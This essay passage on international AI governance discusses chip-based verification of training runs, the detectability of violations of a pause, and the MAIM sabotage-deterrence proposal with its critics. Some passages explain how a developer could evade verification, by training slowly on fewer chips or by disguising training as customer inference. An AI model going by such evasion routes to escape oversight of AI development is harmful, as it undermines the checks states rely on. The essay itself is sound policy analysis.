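1. During training, chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps the matching weights and training data.
3. Inspectors choose a few short stretches of the training at random.
4. Trusted computers repeat those stretches and confirm that they produce the recorded fingerprints.

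A developer that had secretly trained a larger model could not account for all its chips' time. However, nobody has shown that this check works across a whole frontier data centre, and in 2026 IFP was still asking the government to build the first data centre designed for verification. Verification has also become harder since Shavit wrote, because developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt a problem many times and rewarding the best attempts. From outside, this looks a lot like answering customers' questions.

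Cheating quickly on an agreement to pause would still be hard to hide. With 100,000 H100 chips working at 40% of their top speed, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about a month and uses around 140 megawatts, as much electricity as a small city. With 10,000 chips, it takes about ten months but needs only 14 megawatts, and a data centre that size would attract little attention. Inspectors could therefore detect a fast violation much more easily than a slow one. That might be enough to enforce a pause of a few months, but not one that lasted ten years while training methods became more efficient.

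For now, the two countries could verify a limit on the size of new data centres far better than a limit on what models can do. A size limit would be crude, since it would restrict computing for hospitals as well as for dangerous research. Existing chips could also still run automated researchers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposes a form of restraint that does not depend on trust between states. They argue that no major power would accept a rival building an AI that could dominate it. The rival's project would be vulnerable to spying, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes, so any state that tried to pull far ahead should expect others to sabotage its work. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction,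 or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

In the game, the threat of sabotage would make racing alone less attractive. If sabotage succeeded with probability *s*, and success cut the racing country's payoff from 10 points to 2, racing alone would be worth 10 − 8*s* points on average. That is less than the 8 points from mutual restraint when *s* is above one quarter. The threat can therefore deter a country even if the sabotage would usually fail, as long as that country believes the threat.

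Hendrycks and his co-authors think this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend that states say clearly what they would attack and how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and accept some inspections. They also want to keep AI chips and weights away from terrorists. They oppose a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and might respond with force.

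Recent events support part of their case. Data centres are large, fixed and easy to damage. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, drones damaged Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But destroying a data centre does not destroy a model if the company has copies of the model's weights elsewhere. Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more.

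Critics have focused on whether states can see what their rivals are doing. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that superintelligence deterrence has an "observability problem". A nuclear attack is obvious, but a state may not be able to tell whether a rival's next training run will produce a slightly better chatbot or a decisive advantage. It might miss a real breakthrough or attack because of a false alarm. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the proposal would need clearer red lines and better monitoring, so that states would know when to act and have time to do so.

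The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, so it succeeds when neither side acts. MAIM requires a state to strike first, in peacetime, at a company's property on a rival's soil, and hope that the rival does not strike back. American and Chinese leaders might each doubt that the other country would risk a war over a training run, and the threat would not deter a side that thought the other was bluffing.

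Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied that states have always had to act on imperfect intelligence, and that the alternatives are worse because a treaty is hard to verify and an open race is dangerous. They have a point about treaties, but deterrence needs much of the same information as a treaty, including where the chips are and how they are being used. A state that threatens its rival's data centres also gives that rival a strong reason to hide them.
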